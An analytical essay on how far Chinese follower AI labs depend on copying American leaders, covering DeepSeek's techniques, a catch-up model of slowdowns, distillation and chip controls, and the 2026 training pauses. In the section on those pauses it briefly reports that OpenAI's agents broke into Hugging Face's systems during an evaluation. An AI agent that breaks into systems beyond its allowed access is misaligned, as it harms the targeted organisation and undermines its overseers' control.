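Moonshot and DeepSeek publish new methods along with their weights, and other labs use both. A lab that finds new methods can keep improving when the leaders slow down, so whether followers advance mainly by copying depends on how much they find for themselves. DeepSeek has published more of this work than most, and four of its inventions show what followers contribute.

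### Multi-head latent attention

A Transformer writes one token at a time, looking back at all the earlier tokens each time. To avoid repeating calculations, it stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token at every layer. The key helps the model judge whether that token is relevant, and the value holds the information the model takes from it. This store, the KV cache, grows with the length of the text and fills up the chips' memory. Researchers had already shrunk it by making the parallel parts of the attention mechanism, called heads, share keys and values. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), those versions of attention performed worse than the original.

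In May 2024 DeepSeek introduced an alternative with its V2 model. Each head keeps its own keys and values, but the model stores only a short summary, c, and rebuilds them from it when needed. If h is the model's internal signal for a token, then

c = W₁h, keys = W₂c, values = W₃c

The three matrices W are weights, so training determines what the summary keeps. The model also stores a short extra key that records the token's position. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that this method performs about as well as ordinary attention.

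DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers with 128 heads each, and each head's key and value contain 128 numbers apiece. At two bytes per number, storing them in full would take about 4 MB per token, so compressing them saves a lot of memory.

| | Ordinary attention | Latent attention |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers stored per token in each layer | 32,768 | 576 |
| Memory for a 128,000-token text | about 512 GB | about 9 GB |

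The chips DeepSeek used have 80 GB of memory each, so ordinary attention would need more than six of them just to store the data for one long conversation.

### GRPO

DeepSeek published GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method behind R1, in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1-preview. DeepSeek therefore could not have learned the method from o1, though GRPO does build on an older OpenAI method.

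GRPO saves computation by not training the second model that the older method uses. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) adds that such a model is hard to train well, because it must predict the final score after every token, while the real score usually arrives only at the end. Using GRPO with 64 answers to each question, DeepSeek raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH from 46.8% to 51.7%, above that of any other open model with up to 70 billion parameters. The gain was modest, but the method became much more important once labs began training models to reason at length.

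### Two changes in DeepSeek-V4

In an ordinary Transformer, each layer adds its output to a running signal that passes through the whole network. Researchers at ByteDance replaced the single signal with several parallel ones, which they called hyper-connections. If X is the set of parallel signals and F is the layer's calculation, then

X_next = BX + C·F(AX)

A sets the layer's input, C sets where its output goes, and B mixes the parallel signals. This gives the network more room for information with little extra computation. But DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers. If each B enlarged the signal by 10%, 60 layers would enlarge it to about 300 times its original size.

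The company's solution, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), requires every entry of B to be zero or more and every row and column to add up to 1. Such a matrix can shuffle and average the signals but can't enlarge them. The program produces it by rescaling the columns and rows in turn, 20 times.

V4 also shrinks the KV cache further. Many of its layers merge the entries of neighbouring tokens and look up only the merged entries that seem relevant, but keep the most recent tokens uncompressed. With a million tokens of text, V4 Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache that DeepSeek's previous model needed. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from September, uses revised versions of both techniques.

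DeepSeek built V4 partly on the ideas of others, many of whom did not work for the leading labs. Besides ByteDance's hyper-connections, V4 uses Muon, a rule for updating weights that Keller Jordan, then an independent American researcher, developed with others in 2024. Moonshot later showed that Muon worked for large models. V4 still did not reach the frontier. DeepSeek estimated that V4 Pro was about three to six months behind the best models in reasoning.

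### Who adopted them

Other followers adopted DeepSeek's methods quickly. Moonshot used latent attention in Kimi K2. Z.ai adopted DeepSeek Sparse Attention, the lookup step in V4's compressed layers, according to Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow who testified to a House committee in April. GRPO has spread to universities, and Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), has a section on it. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) used GRPO to train models to write formal mathematical proofs. The paper also set aside questions that a model got right or wrong on every attempt, since these teach it nothing, and updated the model only when it had enough useful questions, much as ByteDance researchers had done.

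There is less evidence that leaders adopted followers' inventions. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said that DeepSeek had "advances that we will hope to implement in our systems" (Fortune, 2025). That was only an intention, and Meta was not clearly a leader. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei praised DeepSeek's management of the KV cache and its progress with mixtures of experts. He expected both American and Chinese labs to apply its inventions soon, "to the extent that US labs haven't already discovered them". But he wrote that American companies' costs would fall even if they didn't copy DeepSeek, because they were making similar savings themselves.

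Leaders now say so little about their models' design that outsiders can't check which methods they use. OpenAI's open-weight models from August 2025 are a partial exception. They used the older approach of sharing keys and values between attention heads, but OpenAI may have kept its best methods out of them.

Leaders' secrecy also makes followers look more inventive than they are. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that DeepSeek made real breakthroughs but in some cases only implemented what American companies already knew. If a leader had found latent attention in 2023 and kept quiet, DeepSeek would still have got the credit. But a follower that works out a method itself, without any hint of the leader's work, hasn't depended on the leader, even if the leader knew the method first.

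### Whether less compute means fewer inventions

Epoch AI thinks followers with a tenth of the leaders' compute are unlikely to invent faster than the leaders. A lab with more compute can test more ideas and check whether they still work at larger scales. It can also use more copies of its own best models to speed up research, though Epoch AI thought in April that this help was not yet decisive. Epoch AI cites modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, which OpenAI and Google developed, but grants that those ideas may not have needed much compute to discover.

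Followers can try to make up for having less compute in two other ways, and Epoch AI expects training on leaders' outputs to help more than reproducing their methods. To show how little copied methods might help, it cites an economic study in which a firm's market value rose by 2 to 3% when other firms working on similar technology spent 10% more on research. Market value is a poor stand-in for a model's ability, but an effect this small doesn't suggest that copied methods could offset a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

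Scarcity may also make labs more inventive. Epoch AI accepts that a lab short of compute has a strong reason to look for savings and try risky ideas, while a leader with a very large training run may prefer methods it knows will work. Chan told the committee that Chinese labs had turned to better algorithms and engineering because they lacked chips and money. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 chips, which exchange data with each other more slowly than the chips American labs could buy, so it wrote software that does most of the communication while the chips are doing other calculations.

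Amodei attributed DeepSeek's success to very good engineers rather than scarcity. He cited reports that the company had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation as those American labs used, and guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major American labs had. He runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter chip controls, so he had a reason to deny that the controls had made DeepSeek more inventive. Still, a company with that many chips is a weak example of invention under extreme scarcity.

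Larger training runs don't by themselves give leaders a reason to be cautious. A failed gamble costs a leader more than it costs a follower, but a successful one also saves the leader more. Leaders might be cautious because they could lose their lead if a run fails, while a follower whose gamble fails can fall back on methods the leaders have already shown to work.

The two sides mostly address different questions. Epoch AI asks whether followers can invent faster than leaders. A follower could invent at half the leaders' rate and never catch up by invention alone, yet still make much of its progress without them. Most of DeepSeek's best-known inventions make models cheaper to train or run, while leaders were the first to show what a much bigger or better model could do. But a lab with fixed compute can use a cheaper method to build a better model, so the savings still count as progress.

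### Why copying takes research

In their 1989 paper *Innovation and Learning*, the economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that a company's research does two jobs. It produces new knowledge, and it teaches the company enough to understand and use what others have found. They called the second benefit absorptive capacity. In a simplified version of their model, a company's useful knowledge z is

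z = M + γ(M) × K

M is a company's own research, K is the knowledge available from other companies, and γ is the share of K that the company can absorb, which rises with M.

Suppose other companies have 10 units of knowledge (K), and a company that does M units of research can absorb a share γ = M / (M + 1) of it. If it does no research, it absorbs nothing, and its own knowledge, z, is 0. If it does one unit, it absorbs half of what the others know, and z rises to 6. Five of those six units come from other companies, but the company could not have absorbed them without its own research. Without the other companies, it would still have one unit. Because the amount it gains by copying depends on its research, no single percentage can measure how much of its knowledge came from either. The same problem affects any claim that followers advance "mainly" by copying.

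*Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), by Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, used company data on 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries to estimate the cost of copying. On average, imitating a product cost about 65% as much as developing the original and took about 70% as long. But in about half of the cases the imitator's cost was either less than 40% or more than 90% of the innovator's, and in about one case in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing. Mansfield and his colleagues thought the most expensive cases were usually due to the innovator's superior know-how.

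Their figures include the costs of factories, equipment and starting production, so they don't translate directly to training a model. A follower in AI may pay much less, as DeepSeek probably did when it matched o1 with about a tenth of the compute. But DeepSeek already had a strong base model and its own reinforcement-learning method, and its published cost for V3 leaves out the earlier research and experiments.

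Compute spending at two Chinese followers, MiniMax and Z.ai, suggests that they still do a lot of research. Both had to disclose this spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share spent on the final training runs of released models and compared it with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

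| Company and period | R&D compute spending | Share on final training runs | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |

"Everything else" includes experiments, models that were never released and the generation of training data. If followers could look up what works, they would need little of this and could use most of their compute for final runs. MiniMax does spend a larger share on final runs than OpenAI, as one would expect of a lab that copies, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for its video model, and without that model its share falls to about 12%. The table probably understates the final runs' share of calculations,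 because it measures spending and chips stand idle more often during experiments. Denain and Wu conclude that three companies are too few to settle how much followers save by learning from leaders.

The figures don't show what the experiments were for, either. Z.ai may have spent much of its $189 million on research into how to reproduce a leader's method, which wouldn't make it independent. The figures do support Epoch AI's point about scale. OpenAI had about 40 times as much as MiniMax to spend on compute outside final runs, so it could test many more ideas.

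### A follower's own speed

A follower would almost certainly make some progress with nothing to copy. DeepSeek developed GRPO before anyone had released a reasoning model like o1, and Chan told the committee that distillation did "not fully explain" the progress of Chinese labs. It is much harder to estimate how much progress a follower would make, because nobody has observed one in that position.

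Ho and colleagues' formula gives a very rough idea of what a follower could gain from compute alone. They estimated that capability rises by 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, and by 0.297 a year from better methods and data. A follower that trebled its training compute every year without improving its methods or data would therefore gain about 0.18 a year. That is nearly two-fifths of the 0.48 a developer would gain if it also improved its methods and data at the frontier's pace. The benefit of compute varied widely between the models they studied, and American chip controls are meant to prevent followers from trebling their compute every year.

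A follower's own speed might rise if copying became harder. Cohen and Levinthal expected companies to do more research of their own when outside knowledge was harder to absorb, and data on American manufacturers broadly fitted this. ByteDance made a similar bet when it decided to stop distilling. A lab that can no longer collect a leader's reasoning has to write its own tasks and run more of its own reinforcement learning, and its staff get better at both. But it also has to use scarce compute to rediscover what leaders already know, so its total progress would probably slow at first even as its own speed rose.

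Followers also learn from one another. DeepSeek improved on ByteDance's hyper-connections and adopted an optimiser that Moonshot had scaled up, while Moonshot and Z.ai adopted DeepSeek's attention methods. This exchange would continue even if the leaders slowed down. An estimate of what one Chinese lab could do alone would therefore be too low for the Chinese labs as a group, as long as they keep publishing.

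## What slowing the leaders would do to followers

How much a slowdown among the leaders would slow a follower depends on the follower's own speed. In the equation for the gap, a follower gains s + c(L − F) points a year, where s is its own speed, c its catch-up rate and L − F its distance behind the leaders. Slowing the leaders shrinks the gap, which leaves the follower less to copy, but it doesn't directly change s.

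### If leaders stop or halve their speed

Take the three invented followers from the earlier table, each 5 points behind leaders who gain 15 points a year. If the leaders stop, their speed g falls to zero and the gap after t years is

D(t) = −s/c + (5 + s/c)e^(−ct)

For the follower with an own speed of 0 and a catch-up rate of 3, this is 5e^(−3t), or about 1.1 points after six months and a quarter of a point after a year. It nearly catches up and then stalls. With an own speed of 5 and a catch-up rate of 2, the formula becomes

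D(t) = −2.5 + 7.5e^(−2t)

which reaches zero when e^(−2t) = 1/3, so t = (ln 3)/2 = 0.55 years, or 6.6 months. With an own speed of 10 and a catch-up rate of 1, it is −10 + 15e^(−t), which reaches zero at t = ln 1.5 = 0.41 years, or 4.9 months. A follower that has drawn level has nothing left to copy, so from then on it moves at its own speed.

If the leaders halve their speed to 7.5, the gap moves toward (7.5 − s)/c. That is 2.5 points for the follower with an own speed of 0 and 1.25 points for the follower with an own speed of 5. For the follower with an own speed of 10, it is −2.5 points, so that follower overtakes the leaders. Its gap after t years is −2.5 + 7.5e^(−t), which reaches zero after ln 3 years, or about 13 months. The last row of the table adds a follower that copies nothing and matches the leaders' usual speed on its own.

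| Own speed | Catch-up rate | If leaders stop | Speed afterwards | If leaders halve their speed | Speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | Nearly draws level | 0 | Stays 2.5 points behind | 7.5 |
| 5 | 2 | Level after 6.6 months | 5 | Stays 1.25 points behind | 7.5 |
| 10 | 1 | Level after 4.9 months | 10 | Passes them after 13 months | 10 |
| 15 | 0 | Level after 4 months | 15 | Passes them after 8 months | 15 |

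Slowing the leaders therefore slows followers only down to the speed they could reach on their own. Leaders stay ahead as long as they move faster than that.

The slowdown also takes time to reach the follower. Just after the leaders halve their speed, the follower whose own speed is 5 still gains 15 points a year, because the gap hasn't yet changed. After six months it is gaining about 10 points a year, and after a year 8.5.

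A short pause has a different effect from a lasting one. Suppose the leaders stop for three months and then go back to 15 points a year. Their gap over the three followers that copy shrinks to about 2 points, then widens again towards 5, and the leaders and these followers all end up three months behind where they would have been. The gap over the follower that copies nothing shrinks to 1.25 points and stays there. David Sacks's remark that every month counts fits only this last follower, as does Dario Amodei's limit, that American companies can slow down by no more than their lead. That limit is too strict for a lasting slowdown if followers depend on leaders, but only a little too strict for a complete stop, because followers that advance 5 or 10 points a year on their own draw level within seven months.

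*Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) argues that a one-month American slowdown would not risk the lead. By the equation, a full one-month stop leaves the leaders 3.75 to 3.9 points ahead in all four rows, so the claim is probably right whether or not followers copy.

### Which channels each brake closes

Some measures make leaders discover less, and others only make their discoveries harder to copy.

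| Brake | Do leaders discover less? | What followers lose | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting training | Yes | Anything new, in every channel | Existing models, papers, staff and weights |
| Capping research compute | Yes, to a degree | Some of what would have been new | All five channels |
| Withholding releases | No | The newest models' outputs and weights, and public proof of what they can do | Older models, papers, people and leaks |
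| Restricting access | No | Part of the outputs | Launches, papers, people, released weights |
| Publishing less | No | Papers and technical reports | Launches, outputs, people, released weights |

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, defines pacing as deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping research compute, while continuing to sell AI. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose a narrower slowdown, in which labs would move resources from the riskiest work to safety or to spreading existing AI once automated AI research became dangerous enough. Under either plan, customers could still use the leaders' models, and followers could still collect the models' outputs.

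A cap would slow leaders by proportionally less than it cut their research compute. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one, and that this makes its research perhaps 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. These estimates imply that research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute, so a lab that gave up half its research compute would keep about 70% of its speed. In the invented example, the leaders would slow from 15 points a year to 10.6, which is still faster than a follower whose own speed is 10 points a year.

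ChinaTalk makes a similar point about the lead. If the compute needed for a given result falls 16-fold a year, the earlier compute-to-months formula gives a 12-month lead for a 16-fold compute advantage. Halving the advantage cuts the lead to nine months. Both calculations treat compute as the main reason leaders are ahead.

If leaders keep working at full speed but hold each new model back for an extra six months, the public frontier stands still for those six months and followers have no newer models to copy. The follower with an own speed of 5 closes its distance to that frontier from 5 points to about 0.3, so a leaderboard would show it almost level. But the leaders have gained 7.5 points with their unreleased models and the follower only 4.7, so the real gap has grown to 7.8 points. It eventually settles at 12.5 points, a lag of ten months instead of four.

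The follower whose own speed is 10 would pass the public frontier after 4.9 months and have the best public model for a little over three months, until the leaders' delayed releases overtook it. Anyone judging the policy by public scores would think it was failing.

The real gap grows by the full delay only if followers learn solely from released models. If half of the catch-up rate came from new hires and leaks, which can carry knowledge of unreleased work, the gap would settle at 8.75 points, or seven months. ChinaTalk expects release delays to preserve the real gap and perhaps widen it. It adds two months to the lead Epoch AI measures, because leaders already hold back their best models for months while Chinese labs seem to rush theirs out. mtslive notes that slower public releases need not mean much slower progress inside the labs. That protects the lead, but it also means that delaying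 releases gives safety researchers no relief from what the labs are building.

Restricting access lowers the catch-up rate, but not to near zero, and it probably does least in programming. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' reasoning better, but a model's actions are harder to hide. When a developer uses Claude for programming, its replies contain each instruction to edit a file or run a test, and most of those instructions run on the developer's own computer. ChinaTalk points out that followers can train on those actions and the finished code, check the code with tests, and then run their own reinforcement learning. It also cites research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Other models improved dramatically after training on these reconstructions. Resellers in China also offer Claude through foreign proxies,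 and some sell their customers' conversations as training data.

A badly designed attempt to slow the leaders could also speed up followers. In the comments under Zvi's *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* (2025), Thane Ruthenis distinguished American mistakes that slow only the United States from those that also help others, such as selling off chips or discouraging immigration. In the equation, chips and researchers that moved to followers would raise the followers' own speed.

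Qian doubts that much of this would happen before a slowdown ended. Most Chinese researchers in America have stayed there, and at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it can't turn the extra power into computing without advanced chips, which matter most here. If a cap left American chips idle and Chinese labs managed to rent them, the followers' own speed would rise as the leaders slowed.

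### The water-skier behind a slowing boat

The Economist's article in the Hindustan Times compares a following lab to a water-skier and concludes that the skier might not overtake the towboat even if it slows, which would make it easier for the United States to regulate AI. The equation supports this as long as the leader stays faster than the follower could go alone. Unlike a water-skier, a Chinese lab could almost certainly make some progress without being towed.

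The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* infers heavy dependence from the timing. Since early 2025, the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the leaders. The think tank says a cycle of distilling and releasing explains this better than independent invention does. But a steady lag is consistent with every row of the table above, including the one for a follower that copies nothing.

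The Economist also suggests that American labs may come to regret cutting off distillation. The equation shows what they would gain and lose. When a follower starts from its steady gap, the time it needs to draw level with leaders who stop is

t = ln(g/s) / c

For the follower with an own speed of 5, halving the catch-up rate from 2 to 1 doubles this time from 6.6 months to 13.2, once the gap has had a year or two to widen. If the follower responds as ByteDance has, by building up its own research, and its own speed rises to 7, the time falls to 9.1 months, still longer than the original 6.6. Its own speed would have to exceed about 8.7 for the leaders to have less time than they started with.

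How far leaders can slow down permanently and stay ahead depends only on the follower's own speed. Before the change, they could slow to just over 5 points a year, and afterwards only to just over 7. Ending distillation lets leaders pause for longer, but if it makes followers more self-sufficient, leaders can't slow down as much permanently.

### How large the lead would be without copying

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, say that people should ask what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The second part includes smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers and the help that American models give to Chinese researchers. For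 predicting the effect of a brake, this isn't quite the right division. Smugglers would keep delivering chips if American labs slowed down, so in the equation smuggled chips belong to the follower's own speed.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. It relies on a calculation by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that a 16-fold advantage in compute should produce a lead of about 13 months and that distillation closes about half of that gap. Saif Khan, who told The Economist that the lag could almost double, has also written for IFP, so the two estimates may not be independent.

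A fixed lag of 13 months without copying assumes that the follower's own research would advance as fast as the leaders', because its compute grows as quickly as theirs. Stopping the leaders would not slow that research. Distillation would bring the follower level with them early, but it could not move ahead until its own research caught up in month 13. On this view the leaders could stop for about 13 months before anyone passed them, twice as long as the visible lead suggests. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that a slowdown is more compatible with keeping the American lead than many people think.

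That reading holds only if copied ability is useless as a base for further research. If a distilled model is a better starting point for reinforcement learning, as Hu and colleagues expect, a follower that has caught up can make further progress sooner. It would then take between about six and 13 months to pass the leaders.

### When the teacher stands still

Nathan Lambert writes on Interconnects that whether a student model can outperform its teacher depends a lot on release dates. Normally the leader releases a better model before the student is ready.

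If the leaders stop, that difficulty disappears. The follower can keep collecting from the same model for months, then improve its student with reinforcement learning, as Skywork did with DeepSeek's student model. The reinforcement learning still requires the follower's own compute, so Lambert's argument is consistent with the rule from the equation. A follower can nearly catch up by copying, but how fast it improves after that depends on its own resources.

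Lambert also describes distillation as a shortcut to more compute. A lab that can't buy enough chips can pay to use a leader's model to write and clean its training data. It could keep doing this during a halt in training, as long as the leaders kept selling access to their existing models. Some of the speed that looks like the follower's own would still come from the leaders.

### Anthropic's 2028 paper

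Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) describes two futures. In one, the United States tightens chip controls and disrupts distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the other, it does neither, and Chinese labs stay a few months behind and approach parity. Anthropic argues that a larger lead would reduce the pressure to release models without careful testing, but it would also gain commercially from the measures it recommends.

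In the first scenario, the restrictions would have to weaken copying sharply. The leaders gain 15 points a year, so a lead of 12 to 24 months is 15 to 30 points. To keep a follower that gains 5 points a year on its own that far behind, the catch-up rate would have to fall from 2 to between 0.67 and 0.33, a third to a sixth of its strength. Even if all copying ended at once, the gap would grow from 5 points by 10 points a year, reaching 15 points after a year and 30 after two and a half. The 24-month lead at the upper end of Anthropic's range would therefore not arrive until late 2028.

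Chip controls would make the gap grow faster by slowing the follower's own progress. Anthropic cites an analysis that put Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It adds that a lab needs a minimum of compute to distill effectively, so a chip shortage may reduce copying too. If the follower made no progress of its own and copied nothing, the gap would reach 15 points in eight months and 30 in 20 months. The paper also expects the leaders to accelerate, which would widen the gap faster, although each month of lead would then equal more points.

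### What safety rules would cost

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), Scott Alexander estimated what the safety laws then under discussion would cost. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, at about $5 million and $15 million. He guessed that a large company would spend $25 million on similar tests, about a thousandth of the cost of a next-generation training run. People at AI labs suggested ten times as much, about 1%, mostly because of complexity, staff and delay. Alexander allowed another 1% for stricter rules later. The total of 2% would reduce a tenfold American advantage in compute to about 9.8-fold.

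That change shortens the lead by less than three days, using the formula that converts compute into months. Alexander compares it with selling advanced chips to China, which IFP calculates would cut the compute advantage to about twofold. By the same formula, that would shorten the lead from ten months to three.

Alexander's argument doesn't depend on whether followers copy, because the rules he considers would barely slow the leaders. It is therefore little help in judging a pause of several months, and he accepts that future rules could be strict enough to slow American AI substantially. A percentage of training costs is also a poor measure of delay. A law that made labs wait two months between training runs would cost little money but set progress back two months. Two months of testing before release wouldn't slow progress inside the lab, and would keep the newest outputs from followers.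 Alexander also notes that California's SB 53 makes large developers report how they protect unreleased weights. This would make theft harder if it improved their security.

### Self-improving AI

The Economist reports that researchers at Chinese labs see a further danger in relying on distillation. If AI systems begin to build their own successors, the process may need sophisticated infrastructure that distillers will not have.

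The equation can't represent this worry unless the catch-up rate changes. If automated research doubled the leaders' speed to 30 points a year and catch-up rates stayed the same, the three copying followers would also speed up to 30 and end up four, five and eight months behind. The Chinese researchers are in effect predicting that the catch-up rate would fall. A leader's replies don't contain the software that runs thousands of experiments and chooses which to pursue next, so a follower that had only copied replies would have to build that software itself.

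If they are right, limiting only automated research could hold followers back more effectively than a general slowdown. Leaders would agree not to use automated research systems, and followers that had relied mostly on distillation would lack them anyway. ByteDance might have them, since it is trying to become self-sufficient.

Anthropic's 2028 paper suggests the opposite. In its second scenario, Chinese labs close the gap partly by using American models for their own AI research. Anthropic says Alibaba and SenseTime have already used Claude for such work. So even if the leaders stopped automating their own AI research, followers could still use the leaders' models to automate some of theirs, unless the leaders also stopped selling their best models for that purpose. Nobody has yet tested either prediction.

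### The pauses of 2026

The leading labs came closest to a real slowdown in the summer and autumn of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and at the end of that month Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI again halted training of its most capable models and shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Parrack estimates that OpenAI lost weeks to months in total.

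*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) described the frontier in August as "sort of paused", though no formal agreement existed. It compared the situation to a yellow flag in a motor race, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. The interruption was short, as OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 26 November, according to Zvi in *AI #196*.

Followers show no sign of having slowed in response. Kimi K3 scored 158 on Epoch AI's index in July, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, scored 162. That is about 15 points a year, close to the leaders' usual 14. A reply to Abu Baker notes that an American model, GPT-5.5 Pro, first exceeded 162 on 23 April, six months earlier. The joint American and British test in July also put K3 closer to six months behind in hacking, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

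These figures aren't evidence against dependence, because the pauses were too short to have a visible effect. Even if every leader had stopped completely for a month, a wholly dependent follower would have been only about 0.6 points lower three months after the stop began, and 1.25 points lower in the end. The margin of error on a single model's score is several times larger. The pauses were also partial and did not cover every leader, so while OpenAI held back a model, followers could learn from Anthropic's or Google's.

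Some followers have since reported delays, which their sources attribute to chip restrictions and, in Z.ai's case, safeguards against distillation. None of the sources mentions the pauses at American labs. HeadTopics' *US Chip Curbs and Distillation Crackdown Slow Chinese AI Models* says that the new restrictions on overseas computing could push Z.ai's GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects its usual six months between major models to stretch to 12 or more if it loses overseas computing entirely, and Kimi K4 might not appear until the middle of 2027.

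Any effect of the pauses would probably show up in models released in the first half of 2027, which the chip restrictions and the new safeguards will also affect. The effect would be easier to isolate in followers that can buy chips freely, such as Mistral or Thinking Machines Lab. If they also slowed in those months, the leaders' pauses would be a more plausible cause than American export policy, although the effect of a few weeks' pause may be too small to detect even in those labs.
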